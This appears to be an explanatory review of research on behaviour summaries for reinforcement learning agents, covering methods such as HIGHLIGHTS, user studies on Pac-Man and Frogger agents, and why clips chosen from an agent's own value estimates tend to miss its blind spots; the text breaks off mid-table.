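# Can people find flaws in a learned policy from short summaries of its behaviour?

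## Learned policies, their flaws and the idea of a behaviour summary

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment (usually a simulator), receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward over time. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines the agent's action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network made up of many numbers, so nobody can check it by reading it. Someone has to judge the policy by the agent's behaviour before the agent drives a car or runs traffic lights.

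The obvious way to look for flaws in a policy is to watch recordings of the agent, which takes hours. Since the late 2010s, researchers have worked on behaviour summaries as a shortcut. A behaviour summary is a short text or a small set of clips, each a few seconds of video from one run, that conveys how the agent behaves in general. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and counted summaries as one of four ways to explain a policy as a whole. It is a separate question whether people who see only the summary notice what is wrong with the policy.

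### A small driving example

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A state is the situation the agent is in at one time step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

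Suppose a car on a long straight road decides each second whether to keep going or brake. Keeping going earns 1 point and braking earns 0. A collision subtracts 100 points and ends the episode, which is one complete run. In most states the road is clear. In one state a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, and if the car keeps going, it hits her half the time. If there is no collision, the road stays clear from then on.

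The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one second away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two seconds away for 0.81, so an endless clear road is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also interprets a discount factor of 0.9 as the assumption that the run has a 10% chance of ending at each step.

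A Q-value is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward it will get after taking a given action in a given state. For this car the correct values are easy to work out:

| State | Keep going | Brake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = −45 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 54 |

A policy that always takes the action with the higher Q-value drives on when the road is clear and brakes for the pedestrian. The last column is the state importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, which measures how much reward a wrong action would lose. A critical state is defined slightly differently, as one where the agent rates one action far above all the others. If the car could also swerve, with a Q-value of 8.5, the pedestrian state would keep its importance of 54 but would no longer be critical,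 because braking and swerving would be about equally good.

A real agent has to learn these numbers. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, it corrects its estimate a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ the discount factor and α the size of the correction. The estimates depend on experience, so a car that never encountered a pedestrian in training had no chance to learn that braking is worth more than driving on, and its Q-values when one appears could be almost anything.

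### Equal averages, unequal policies

Developers commonly compare policies by average reward per episode, which can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a scoring scheme gives car A 90 points on each of 100 trips. Car B is faster and earns 100 points on 99 trips. On the remaining trip, it hits a pedestrian who steps out in heavy rain, and it scores −900. Car B's total is 9,900 − 900 = 9,000, so both cars average 90 points per trip.

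Trained agents show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested algorithms meant to keep safety violations within a budget, set at a cost of 25 per episode. On one simulated navigation task, policies trained with the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) gives a milder example, in which two policies for crossing a grid beside a cliff had expected returns of 0.484 and 0.479, but one led to more falls.

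### Bias, blind spots and undesired behaviour

A bias is a consistent tendency in a policy's ordinary behaviour. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe an example they call mild myopia. An agent collects treasure on a small grid, earning 10 points for a large treasure and 1 for a small one, but its developers have set the discount factor to 0.3 when it should be 0.99. A large treasure five steps away is then worth 10 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.02 points, against 0.3 for a small treasure one step away, so the agent keeps settling for small treasures. With the right discount factor, the large treasure would be worth about 9.5 points and the small one 0.99.

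Blind spots are harder to see. Broadly, a blind spot is any kind of situation in which the agent acts wrongly while its own estimates signal no problem. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road with an ambulance close by, it confidently drives on when it should pull over. Its representation of the world has no feature for ambulances, so it can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, and more practice in that simulator won't help. The paper formally defines a simulator state as a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to the agent, so many acceptable outcomes in a simulator state don't prove it safe. An unfamiliar situation, one unlike those the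 agent met in training, often produces a blind spot, but the agent may also handle it well.

Undesired behaviour comes from a problem with the reward, and the agent's estimates may be quite accurate. One fault that Rachum and colleagues propose is a traffic-light controller that flips its signals back and forth. It does this because flipping increases the number of cars passing per second, which the reward measures, even though the queues get longer.

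A viewer needs something different to spot each of these flaws. Nearly every clip of the short-sighted treasure hunter shows its bias, but picking up one small treasure looks sensible, so the viewer has to notice the repetition. The ambulance fault is visible only in clips that include an ambulance. A viewer could watch the traffic-light flaw from start to finish and approve, if nobody has told them that queue length is what matters.

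Developers have roughly three ways to look for flaws in a learned policy. A behaviour summary shows a person a small selection of the agent's behaviour. A full replay is the complete recording of one or more episodes, and takes its entire running time to watch. An automated diagnostic is a program that searches for, flags or explains failures without a person watching the runs. For example, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a predictor of which tracks would make a simulated car crash and tested the car on those tracks.

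### What a summary has to select

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, posed summarising an agent's behaviour as a research problem. They started from the fact that an agent can face too many states to list its action in each one. A self-driving car, for example, bases its decisions on speed, weather, road conditions and a stream of sensor readings, and even an experienced driver will never have considered many of the combinations, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front. Amir and colleagues split the task into extracting the states worth showing, representing them in terms a person understands, and building an interface to show them.

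The formal version came a year later. Given a simulator of the agent, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, ask for a set of state-action pairs

T = ⟨(s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ)⟩

The problem can be defined as finding the best k pairs for a viewing budget k, or as finding the smallest set of pairs that meets a guarantee, such as coverage of the state space. When the budget is tight, the choice of states is decisive. If a summary of car B consists of five clips, each from a different trip picked at random, there is a 5% chance that one comes from the fatal trip, and even that clip may show the wrong few seconds.

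One possible criterion for selecting states is their importance, which is the basis of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018) tested on people. Importance alone can fill the summary with near-copies of one dramatic moment, so Amir and colleagues add coverage of different kinds of state. They also suggest considering how likely the agent is to meet a state, though a strong preference for likely states would exclude rare ones such as the pedestrian in the rain. To help people choose between agents, they propose showing the states where the agents disagree.

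Another approach picks the examples from which someone could best reconstruct the rest of the policy. But nobody knows how people generalise from clips. A viewer might guess the agent's goal and reason from there, or might expect the same action in similar-looking states. Amir and colleagues report computational tests in which a summary built for one of these ways of generalising often led to poor reconstruction when the other was used.

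They also conjecture that a summary of important states might be the best kind for finding blind spots. This seems doubtful for blind spots like the ambulance. State importance is computed from the agent's own Q-values, and an agent that cannot tell the ambulance from ordinary traffic assigns the same Q-values to both. If little is at stake in ordinary traffic, the gap between the Q-values of different actions is small, and the algorithm leaves the clip out. The conjecture is more likely to hold where that gap is large but the wrong action has the highest Q-value.

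A summary can also fail because of how it represents the agent's state or how it is presented to viewers. The state may be a long list of sensor readings, which someone has to reduce to, say, a map with a few labels. If the fault depends on a reading that the map leaves out, the viewer can't connect the two. Amir and colleagues favour video for robots and cars, and suggest text or charts for something like an investment adviser. They would also let viewers ask the system their own questions, since an automatic selection may miss the situations a particular user cares about.

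### Rating, choosing, locating, repairing

Researchers give participants quite different tasks but describe the results in similar words. A participant may rate a summary, choose the better of two agents, locate a fault, or repair one. Amir and colleagues already put two different tasks, judging which agent will perform better and spotting blind spots, under a single entry in their list of evaluation measures.

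Participants' ratings are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed 100 online participants explanations of agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. Each agent had trained for one of four goals, and participants had to pick the right one from a list, so guessing would give 25%. They chose correctly 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent acting from a similar situation, 34.9% with a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with a heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced it. Yet they rated their understanding almost equally for the video (3.56 out of 5) and the next-action description (3.50), although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. Ratings were lowest for the text and chart of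 expected rewards, which had produced the second-highest accuracy.

One of the four agents was trained to lose a life as fast as possible. Even with the video, people identified it in only 45 of 100 answers, and in 49 they took it for an agent that was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. These explanations cover single moments rather than summarising behaviour, and four questions per method is a small test. Still, a high rating for a summary is no evidence that its viewers have understood the agent.

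Choosing the better of two agents is at least a task with a right answer, but a general impression can be enough to get it right. Someone who has seen a few clips of cars A and B might prefer A because B takes corners sharply, and would be right without knowing how either car handles pedestrians in the rain. Random guessing would also be right half the time. If both agents share a flaw, the choice cannot reveal it.

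To locate a fault, a person has to say in what kind of situation the agent goes wrong and what it does there. Researchers need to know the actual fault to score such answers, so many experiments use a planted fault, a defect that the researchers build into the agent. A careful experiment would also include an agent without faults, to see how often people report faults that aren't there.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings record opinions and that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. For debugging they propose five measures, here applied to the car:

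| Measure | Question for the participant | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the car brake or keep going here? | Can be easy to guess; reveals little about long runs |
| Goal | Which of these goals did the car train for? | Needs several reward functions, each with its own trained agent |
| Sub-goal | What is the car working towards in the next few seconds? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
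| Counterfactual policy | What change in the scene would make the car brake? | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | (A timer runs during the other questions) | Very noisy |

They also recommend a comparison condition with no explanation, to identify questions that people can answer without one. These methods are clearly better than ratings, but all except the timer test prediction. A participant who correctly predicts that the car will not slow down for the ambulance gets full marks without having to say that it should.

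Repair is the task that Rachum and colleagues want to add. Their benchmark, so far a design without results, hands a broken agent and an explanation method to a language model that writes code, and scores how much of the lost performance the model restores:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken), cut off at 0 and 1

If the sound agent earns 90 points, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 65, the score is 0.5. In one condition the model receives a plain description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues still expect it to fall short of a perfect score in some cases, because fixing a fault can be harder than diagnosing it. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the model diagnosed the fault. Retraining on more varied data may well remove a fault that nobody has identified, and by design, the benchmark doesn't require the model to state the cause.

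## Pac-Man: choosing clips by the agent's own estimates

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, runs an agent many times and keeps the clips around the states with the highest importance. Saulières lists several later methods that build on it, for example by adding heat maps of what the agent attends to. Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets worth 10 points each and avoiding ghosts, which chase her 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. A power pellet is worth 50 points and briefly lets her eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

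### From 50 games to five clips

The algorithm scores each state by its importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over the actions available in the state. In this version of the game there are at most four, one for each direction. While the agent plays, the program does the following at every step:

1. It adds the current state and the agent's action to a rolling record of the last 40, dropping the oldest.
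2. It computes the state's importance from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets a place only if its importance is higher than the lowest one there, and the clip with the lowest importance drops out.
4. Ten steps after a state gets a place, the program saves the rolling record as that state's clip. The clip therefore contains 29 states of lead-up, the important state itself and 10 states of aftermath.
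5. For 50 steps after a state gets a place, no other state can get one, which prevents overlapping clips.

A priority queue holds the clips and keeps the lowest-scoring one ready for removal. After 50 games, five clips remain, totalling 200 states. Each clip includes the lead-up and aftermath because a single state means little out of context. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car, where a viewer learns almost nothing from watching one second of its driving.

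Choosing clips during play saves memory because the program doesn't have to store whole games, but it can miss important states. Suppose the program chooses a state with an importance of 15, and 20 steps later the agent reaches one with an importance of 40. The 50-step wait prevents the program from choosing the second state, and the first clip ends too early to show it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, avoided this by recording 10,000 steps first and then choosing states in order of importance.

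### A worked example with six states

Suppose the summary has room for three clips, and the agent reaches these six states in order, more than 50 steps apart. The Q-values are invented.

| State | Situation | Best move | Worst move | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quiet corridor with pellets both ways | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| B | Ghost close behind, upper corridor | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| C | Power pellet one step away | 60 | 40 | 20 |
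| D | Ghost close behind, lower corridor | 47 | 5 | 42 |
| E | Edible ghost one step away | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| F | Ghost about to come out of a side tunnel | 51 | 50 | 1 |

States A, B and C fill the summary first. D has an importance of 42, so it replaces A, which has the lowest score. E, with a score of 35, then replaces C, which has 20. F scores only 1, so it is left out. The viewer sees B, D and E, which show two nearly identical escapes and one ghost being eaten.

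Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to reduce this kind of repetition. Once the summary is full, a new state competes only with the clip most similar to it. Similarity can be measured, for example, as the distance between two states when each is a list of numbers. D is most similar to B and replaces it because D's score is higher, 42 to 40. If E is most similar to C, it replaces C. F resembles A if the agent's description of the state leaves out the tunnel, but F's score is only 1 and A's is 2, so A stays. The summary is now A, D and E. It shows one escape instead of two, and it keeps an ordinary corridor that HIGHLIGHTS would have thrown out.

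### Two experiments on picking the better player

Amir and Amir trained one agent for 200 episodes, one for 400 and one for 2,000. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points per game, respectively. Participants recruited online learned the rules of the game and had to pass a quiz. They then watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. Every participant compared all three pairs of agents using each of the three kinds of summary, making nine choices in total.

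The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of picking five clips. One took clips at random from the agent's games. The other took the first clips the agent produced, which is roughly what someone would see if they only had time for the start of a recording. The second experiment had 48 participants and replaced the first-clips method with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

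Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, their odds would be 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.38, the odds would rise to 3.57, meaning people would choose correctly 78% of the time.

| Participants | Comparison | Odds ratio | Pairs of agents with a significant difference |
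|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | HIGHLIGHTS over first clips | 12.09 | All three |
| 40 | HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 2.38 | 400 and 2,000 episodes |
| 48 | HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 3.06 | All three |
| 48 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips | 5.15 | All three |
| 48 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS | 4.2 (for this pair) | 200 and 400 episodes |

Clips of important states helped people choose between agents. Their advantage over random clips is more informative than their advantage over the first clips, which were a very poor guide. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had an advantage over plain HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Participants also did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on that pair than the earlier group had, which made the new variant look better, but the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data.

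The first clips misled people most on what should have been the easiest choice, between the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game. Participants often called its play risky, and one predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game before the weaker agent's. The best agent could escape the ghosts and then eat them after reaching a power pellet, but the first clips didn't show this. Anyone who reviews a policy by watching the start of a recording could make the same mistake. No participants watched whole games, so the experiments don't show whether five good clips are better or worse than a full replay.

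With HIGHLIGHTS, participants often explained their choice by naming a skill, such as eating ghosts. Others noted that one agent had "more of the screen cleared", which is an unreliable basis for choosing because it depends partly on how late in the game the clip comes. In the second experiment, several people preferred the 400-episode agent because the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the 200-episode agent included a clip in which a ghost caught it.

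That last group had noticed a failure, but nobody asked them what kind of situation led to it or whether it would happen again. The experiments measured whether people could choose the better agent. The agents had no planted faults, and the weaker ones had trained for less time. Amir and Amir worried that viewers would give too much weight to single events, and recommended telling them how likely each situation was.

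*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about the early studies, that they mainly tested how proficient people thought an agent was. The paper adds criteria such as how often a state occurs and how uncertain the agent is, and it describes clips chosen by importance as representative of the agent's best performance. Amir and Amir had compared their summaries to the highlight reels of sports scouts, but wanted theirs to include failures too. The importance formula doesn't itself favour success, but in practice, when an agent rates its options very differently, it takes the one it rates highest. If its ratings are accurate, the clip shows it doing well.

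### Confidence and accuracy

After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, participants choosing between the 400- and 2,000-episode agents were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. On the other two pairs, accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants were significantly more confident with random clips on one pair and with HIGHLIGHTS on the other.

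The second experiment's results were just as mixed. HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did, again without making them more confident. People were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS on two pairs, but they were also more accurate on only one of those pairs.

Amir and Amir's explanation is that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. This seems plausible, though they didn't test it. If it is right, the problem is more serious for finding faults than for choosing agents. A reviewer who has watched five competent clips can't tell from them that a sixth kind of situation exists, so feeling sure is little reason to stop looking.

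Participants also rated how helpful the summaries were, and on average they preferred HIGHLIGHTS to both simpler methods. In the first experiment, however, the preference was significant only for summaries of the best agent. One explanation is that the best agent had more skills to show. Another, offered by Amir and Amir, is that the less-trained agents had less accurate Q-values, so the algorithm may have picked worse clips for them.

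### Dangers missing from the agent's estimates

That second explanation points to a weakness in the method itself. In state F, a ghost is about to come out of a side tunnel. If it will catch Pac-Man unless she turns back, the correct values could be 44 for turning back and 4 for continuing. The importance would then be 40, enough for F to replace E in the HIGHLIGHTS summary. But this agent has never learned about the tunnel. It rates continuing at 51 and turning back at 50, so the importance is 1 and the summary leaves F out.

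HIGHLIGHTS therefore tends to show the dangers an agent has learned about and omit the ones it hasn't, which are the ones a reviewer needs to see to find its blind spots. The omission may do little harm when people are ranking agents, since skill in familiar dangers is a fair guide to the score. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents might not recognise the states people would consider important. The 2022 survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* also warns that summary methods depend on Q-values, which can be inexact and are hard to compare between agents.

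A clip's lead-up can sometimes show a mistake that the agent's estimates did not reflect at first. If the agent recognises the ghost once it has left the tunnel, importance jumps a few steps after the wrong turn. A clip around that later state starts 29 states earlier, so it would include the turn. The lead-up does not help in the ambulance example, because the car's estimates never reflect the problem. If the simulator contains no ambulances, no scoring rule can select a clip of one.

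Wrong estimates can also make trivial states look important. Huber and colleagues found this when they moved from the simple game with four actions to the Atari version with nine. Some of the nine, such as "left" and "up-left", often have the same effect. Two of their three agents clearly neglected certain actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low. The importance scores, which subtract the lowest Q-value, then reflected how little the agent had practised an action and were no longer useful. Amir and Amir had predicted this kind of problem in games with many actions.

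Huber and colleagues switched to the gap in estimated value between the best and second-best actions. This excludes the arbitrary low values, but a dangerous state with two good actions, such as the pedestrian state when the car can brake or swerve, now scores close to zero.

Choosing clips by Q-values can select unhelpful moments even when the Q-values are accurate. In a Pac-Man example from *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the important states are those right beside food, because eating it or moving away makes a large immediate difference. A poor choice of route several turns earlier would score much lower. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports a related problem in studies that showed people what would have happened after a different action. In states with a large Q-value gap, the agents had a strong incentive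 to return to their original path after one forced deviation, so the two clips looked almost identical. The researchers instead ranked states by the value of the last state reached.

### Attempts at a better measure

Amir and Amir suggested several repairs, including replacing the gap with another statistic, such as the variance of the Q-values. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists two similar alternatives. One of them, which researchers have used to find critical states, is the best action's Q-value minus the average. For state F, with two possible moves, that gives 51 − 50.5 = 0.5, which doesn't reveal the tunnel because the Q-values themselves are wrong.

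Their more promising suggestion was to combine importance scores from several agents instead of relying on one. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, did something close to this when comparing pairs of agents. They added the two agents' estimates together and scored each disagreement by how much the states reached several steps later differed in value. Combining estimates can expose a danger that at least one agent has learned about, but agents trained in the same simulator may well have the same gap in what they learned.

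Amir and colleagues proposed having people program their own simple agents for the same task, then using the situations their code distinguishes as candidates for the summary. For example, if someone's driving agent had a rule for ambulances, situations with ambulances would become candidates, whatever the trained agent's Q-values were. Amir and colleagues did not test this proposal, which would require a good deal of work from people.

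A separate estimate of danger is another option. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, trained one network to predict future reward and another to predict the future cost of safety violations:

Q_risk(s, a) = expected sum of future violation costs, with later ones discounted

They call a state safety-critical if the policy chooses an action there whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. They use these risk estimates to annotate a graph of the agent's behaviour, but the estimates could also be used to select clips. The summary would then no longer miss a dangerous move just because the agent rates it highly. But the risk network learns from recorded violations, so it could easily miss a danger that never led to one. It also can't distinguish two situations that have the same description in the data.

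The idea of scoring a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, got a fuller trial in December 2025. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply each state's Q-value gap by a second term and average the result over the run:

I(run) = average of [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)] × R(s, a)

They tried several versions of R. The best one measures closeness to the goal by dividing the agent's estimated value of the current state by its estimated value of the final state. They collected runs from throughout training, good and bad, and looked at the five with the highest scores. On a simulated Moon landing, those five averaged 207 points and took 319 steps. The five that ranked highest by the Q-value gap alone averaged 117 points and reached the 1,000-step limit. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the difference was tiny, at 68.8 steps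 against 70.0.

The researchers then took the best run under each measure and, at every state along it, forced the agent to take a different action before letting it continue. Every deviation from the run chosen using the new measure led to a worse result, while some deviations from the run chosen using the gap alone led to a better one.

This is good evidence that the new measure finds successful runs, but a reviewer looking for faults needs the unsuccessful ones. The landings that used up all 1,000 steps might well be more useful to that reviewer. Reading the ranking from the bottom wouldn't reliably find faults, because an agent heading into a danger it doesn't recognise gives its situation a high value until the end. Averaging also dilutes rare events. In the driving example from the previous section, leaving out R, a run with one pedestrian state (importance 54) and 99 clear-road states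 (importance 1) would average only 1.53. Clifford F and colleagues did not test the method on people. They also found it less informative when all the runs came from a fully trained agent, since those runs were nearly equally good.

### Choosing clips that let a viewer predict the rest

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, started from the viewer instead of from importance. They assume some model M of how a person generalises from examples, and look for the k state-action pairs T that maximise

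ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the agent's actual policy, π̂ is the policy a viewer of type M would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two are. The formula does not include a Q-value gap.

Lage and colleagues built two artificial viewers, one that imitates what the agent did in similar states and one that infers the agent's goal. Each viewer had its own algorithm for selecting clips, and they tested what happened when one viewer received a summary built for the other.

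One test used a grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depends on the colour. The summaries were the ones later shown to people. When each viewer had the summary meant for it, the imitating viewer correctly predicted 63% of the agent's remaining actions and the goal-inferring viewer 91%. Swapping the summaries cut accuracy to between 20% and 24%. The mismatch mattered less in a small Pac-Man game, where the goal-inferring viewer did about as well with either summary.

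Each of the 147 participants in the human study saw one summary, then predicted nine of the agent's actions in states the summary didn't include. Some worked on the coloured grid. The rest worked on a simulated HIV treatment with disguised names, in which the agent uses six blood measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs.

| Task | Summary for imitation | Summary for goal inference | Random guessing |
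|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

When asked how they had made their predictions on the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, and only one described inferring a goal. Consistent with this, the summary built for imitation helped them. On the grid, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference on that task. The 20 or so people who had inferred a goal got 66% of their predictions right, against 27% for the 11 who had imitated, but the first group may simply have understood the task better.

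Matching the summary to the viewer can therefore help, but nobody can assume in advance which model fits. People were also much less accurate than artificial viewers given matching summaries. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to tile colours. The study didn't compare these summaries with summaries of random or important states, so it doesn't show whether optimising for reconstruction is better for people than either.

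Like the Pac-Man experiments, this study did not ask anyone to find a fault. The selection rule could also miss one. If a fault affects one state in a hundred, a viewer who predicts every other state correctly is already 99% accurate, so including a clip of the fault gains little. The ambulance case is even harder because the car drives on as usual, which is exactly what an imitating viewer who has seen only ordinary traffic would predict. The ambulance clip would not improve that viewer's accuracy, so the algorithm would treat it as redundant.

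A real viewer would probably expect the car to pull over, and so would learn a great deal from the clip. Later work has moved towards modelling the individual viewer. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, criticised one-size-fits-all summaries and developed personalised ones. A method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) estimates what the viewer currently believes about the agent's reward and picks the examples that best correct that belief. In principle, such a method could choose the ambulance clip because it contradicts what the viewer expects, but only if its model of the viewer included the belief that cars should make way for ambulances.

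## Frogger: summaries of agents with built-in deficits

Unlike the Pac-Man agents, the agents in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) had known deficits built in. The study asked people where each agent needed practice. This task is closer to finding a flaw than choosing the better player is, although participants only had to tick regions on a list. The study also chose clips using seven criteria instead of the single importance score used by HIGHLIGHTS.

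### Three frogs

In Frogger, the player moves a frog from a strip of grass at the bottom of the screen across a road, over a second strip of grass, and across a river to the lilypads at the top. Cars and water both kill the frog, so it has to cross the river by jumping between floating logs. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, after which the cars and logs speed up. A player has three lives and 100 moves per level, and also loses a life by running out of moves.

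Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents for 2,000 games each. The agents observe only what lies in each of four directions: nothing, water, a car, a log, a lilypad or the edge of the screen. Reaching a lilypad earns 5,000 points, and dying normally loses 200.

The optimised agent has a tuned field of view that lets it detect cars up to 60 pixels to the side and 40 pixels (one move) ahead or behind.

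The high-vision agent sees cars at 140 and 120 pixels, but its description of the state records only that there is a car in some direction, not how far away it is. The agent crosses the road very cautiously and often runs out of moves.

The fear-water agent sees as well as the optimised one, but it loses 10,000 points when it drowns and earns only 5,000 for reaching a lilypad. If a river crossing fails with probability p, and we ignore everything else, an attempt with the normal 200-point penalty is worth 5,000(1 − p) − 200p, which is positive unless the frog drowns more than 96% of the time. With the larger penalty, an attempt is worthwhile only if the frog drowns less than a third of the time, and it drowns much more often than that early in training. The researchers also started this agent's Q-values at 0 instead of 5,000, which gave it less reason to explore. It learned to cross the road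 but not to jump onto the logs.

They then ran each agent for another 2,000 games:

| Agent | Average level | Drowned | Hit by a car | Ran out of moves | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.7 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.2 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.0 |

These games supplied the correct answers for the user study. The share of time an agent spent in each region showed where it usually was, and the number of deaths in each region showed where it needed practice.

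The second measure is seriously flawed because it leaves out lives lost by running out of moves, which make up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses and 40% of the fear-water agent's. The fear-water agent also never drowned, so by this measure it needs no practice on the river, even though Sequeira and Gervasio themselves name jumping onto logs as its greatest difficulty.

### Seven criteria for choosing clips

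| Clips show | Selection rule | Flaw they could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | Highest number of visits | A bad habit, such as waiting on the road |
| Infrequent states | Lowest number of visits | A gap in the agent's experience |
| Certain actions | The agent nearly always does the same thing here | A mistake it makes consistently |
| Uncertain actions | Its choices here are spread over several actions | A situation it hasn't learned to handle |
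| Value maxima | No state that follows has a higher value | A wrong goal |
| Value minima | No state that follows has a lower value | Poor recovery from trouble |
| A sequence | A likely path from a minimum to a maximum | A strategy that stops short of the task |

The value of a state is the highest Q-value available there. For certainty, the program looks at how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the N possible actions:

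evenness(s) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the fraction of visits to state s on which the agent took action a. A state scores 0 if the agent always goes up there, and 1 if it picks all four directions equally often. If it goes up 90% of the time and left 10%, the state scores 0.23. The counts include the training games, so a state can score as uncertain because the agent found it hard to learn. The clips come only from the later test games.

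To find a sequence, the program builds a graph of all the states the agent visited, linked by the moves between them. It then finds the most likely route from a minimum to each maximum and picks the maximum with the best combination of likelihood and value. The viewer sees the agent move from a bad position to one it has learned to treat as good.

### The user study

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and excluded five who had done badly on a quiz about the rules or rushed through the survey. The remaining 77 saw summaries of 11 types:

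- Six types had four clips each, all chosen by one criterion.
- Three mixed opposites, such as two clips of maxima and two of minima.
- One had six clips, one for each criterion except the sequence.
- One was a single sequence.

Most clips lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds. The sequence could run to 80 steps, nearly as long as a summary of four clips.

Each participant saw six of the 11 summary types, picked at random, and watched all three agents side by side for each type. Between 36 and 50 people judged each type. The instructions called the agents "players", and the videos didn't show the level, points, lives or remaining moves. Participants ticked the regions where each player spent most of its time and the regions where it needed more practice. They also rated, from 1 to 5, whether each player could reach advanced levels, whether it needed help, and how confident they were in their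 answers. Nobody watched random clips or whole games, so the study can only compare these summaries with one another.

To score the region questions, the researchers turned the answers into a distribution over the four regions and compared it with the distribution from the games. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all:

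JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose an agent loses every life on the road. If everyone names the road, the divergence is 0. If half name the road and half the river, it is 0.31. If the answers are spread evenly over the four regions, it is 0.55, and if everyone names the river, it is 1.

### Good moments, bad moments and mixtures

The table gives the divergence for where each agent needed practice. The last two columns measure how far participants' average ratings of the three agents departed from the agents' relative results in level reached and lives lost.

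| Summary | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water | Relative level | Relative need for help |
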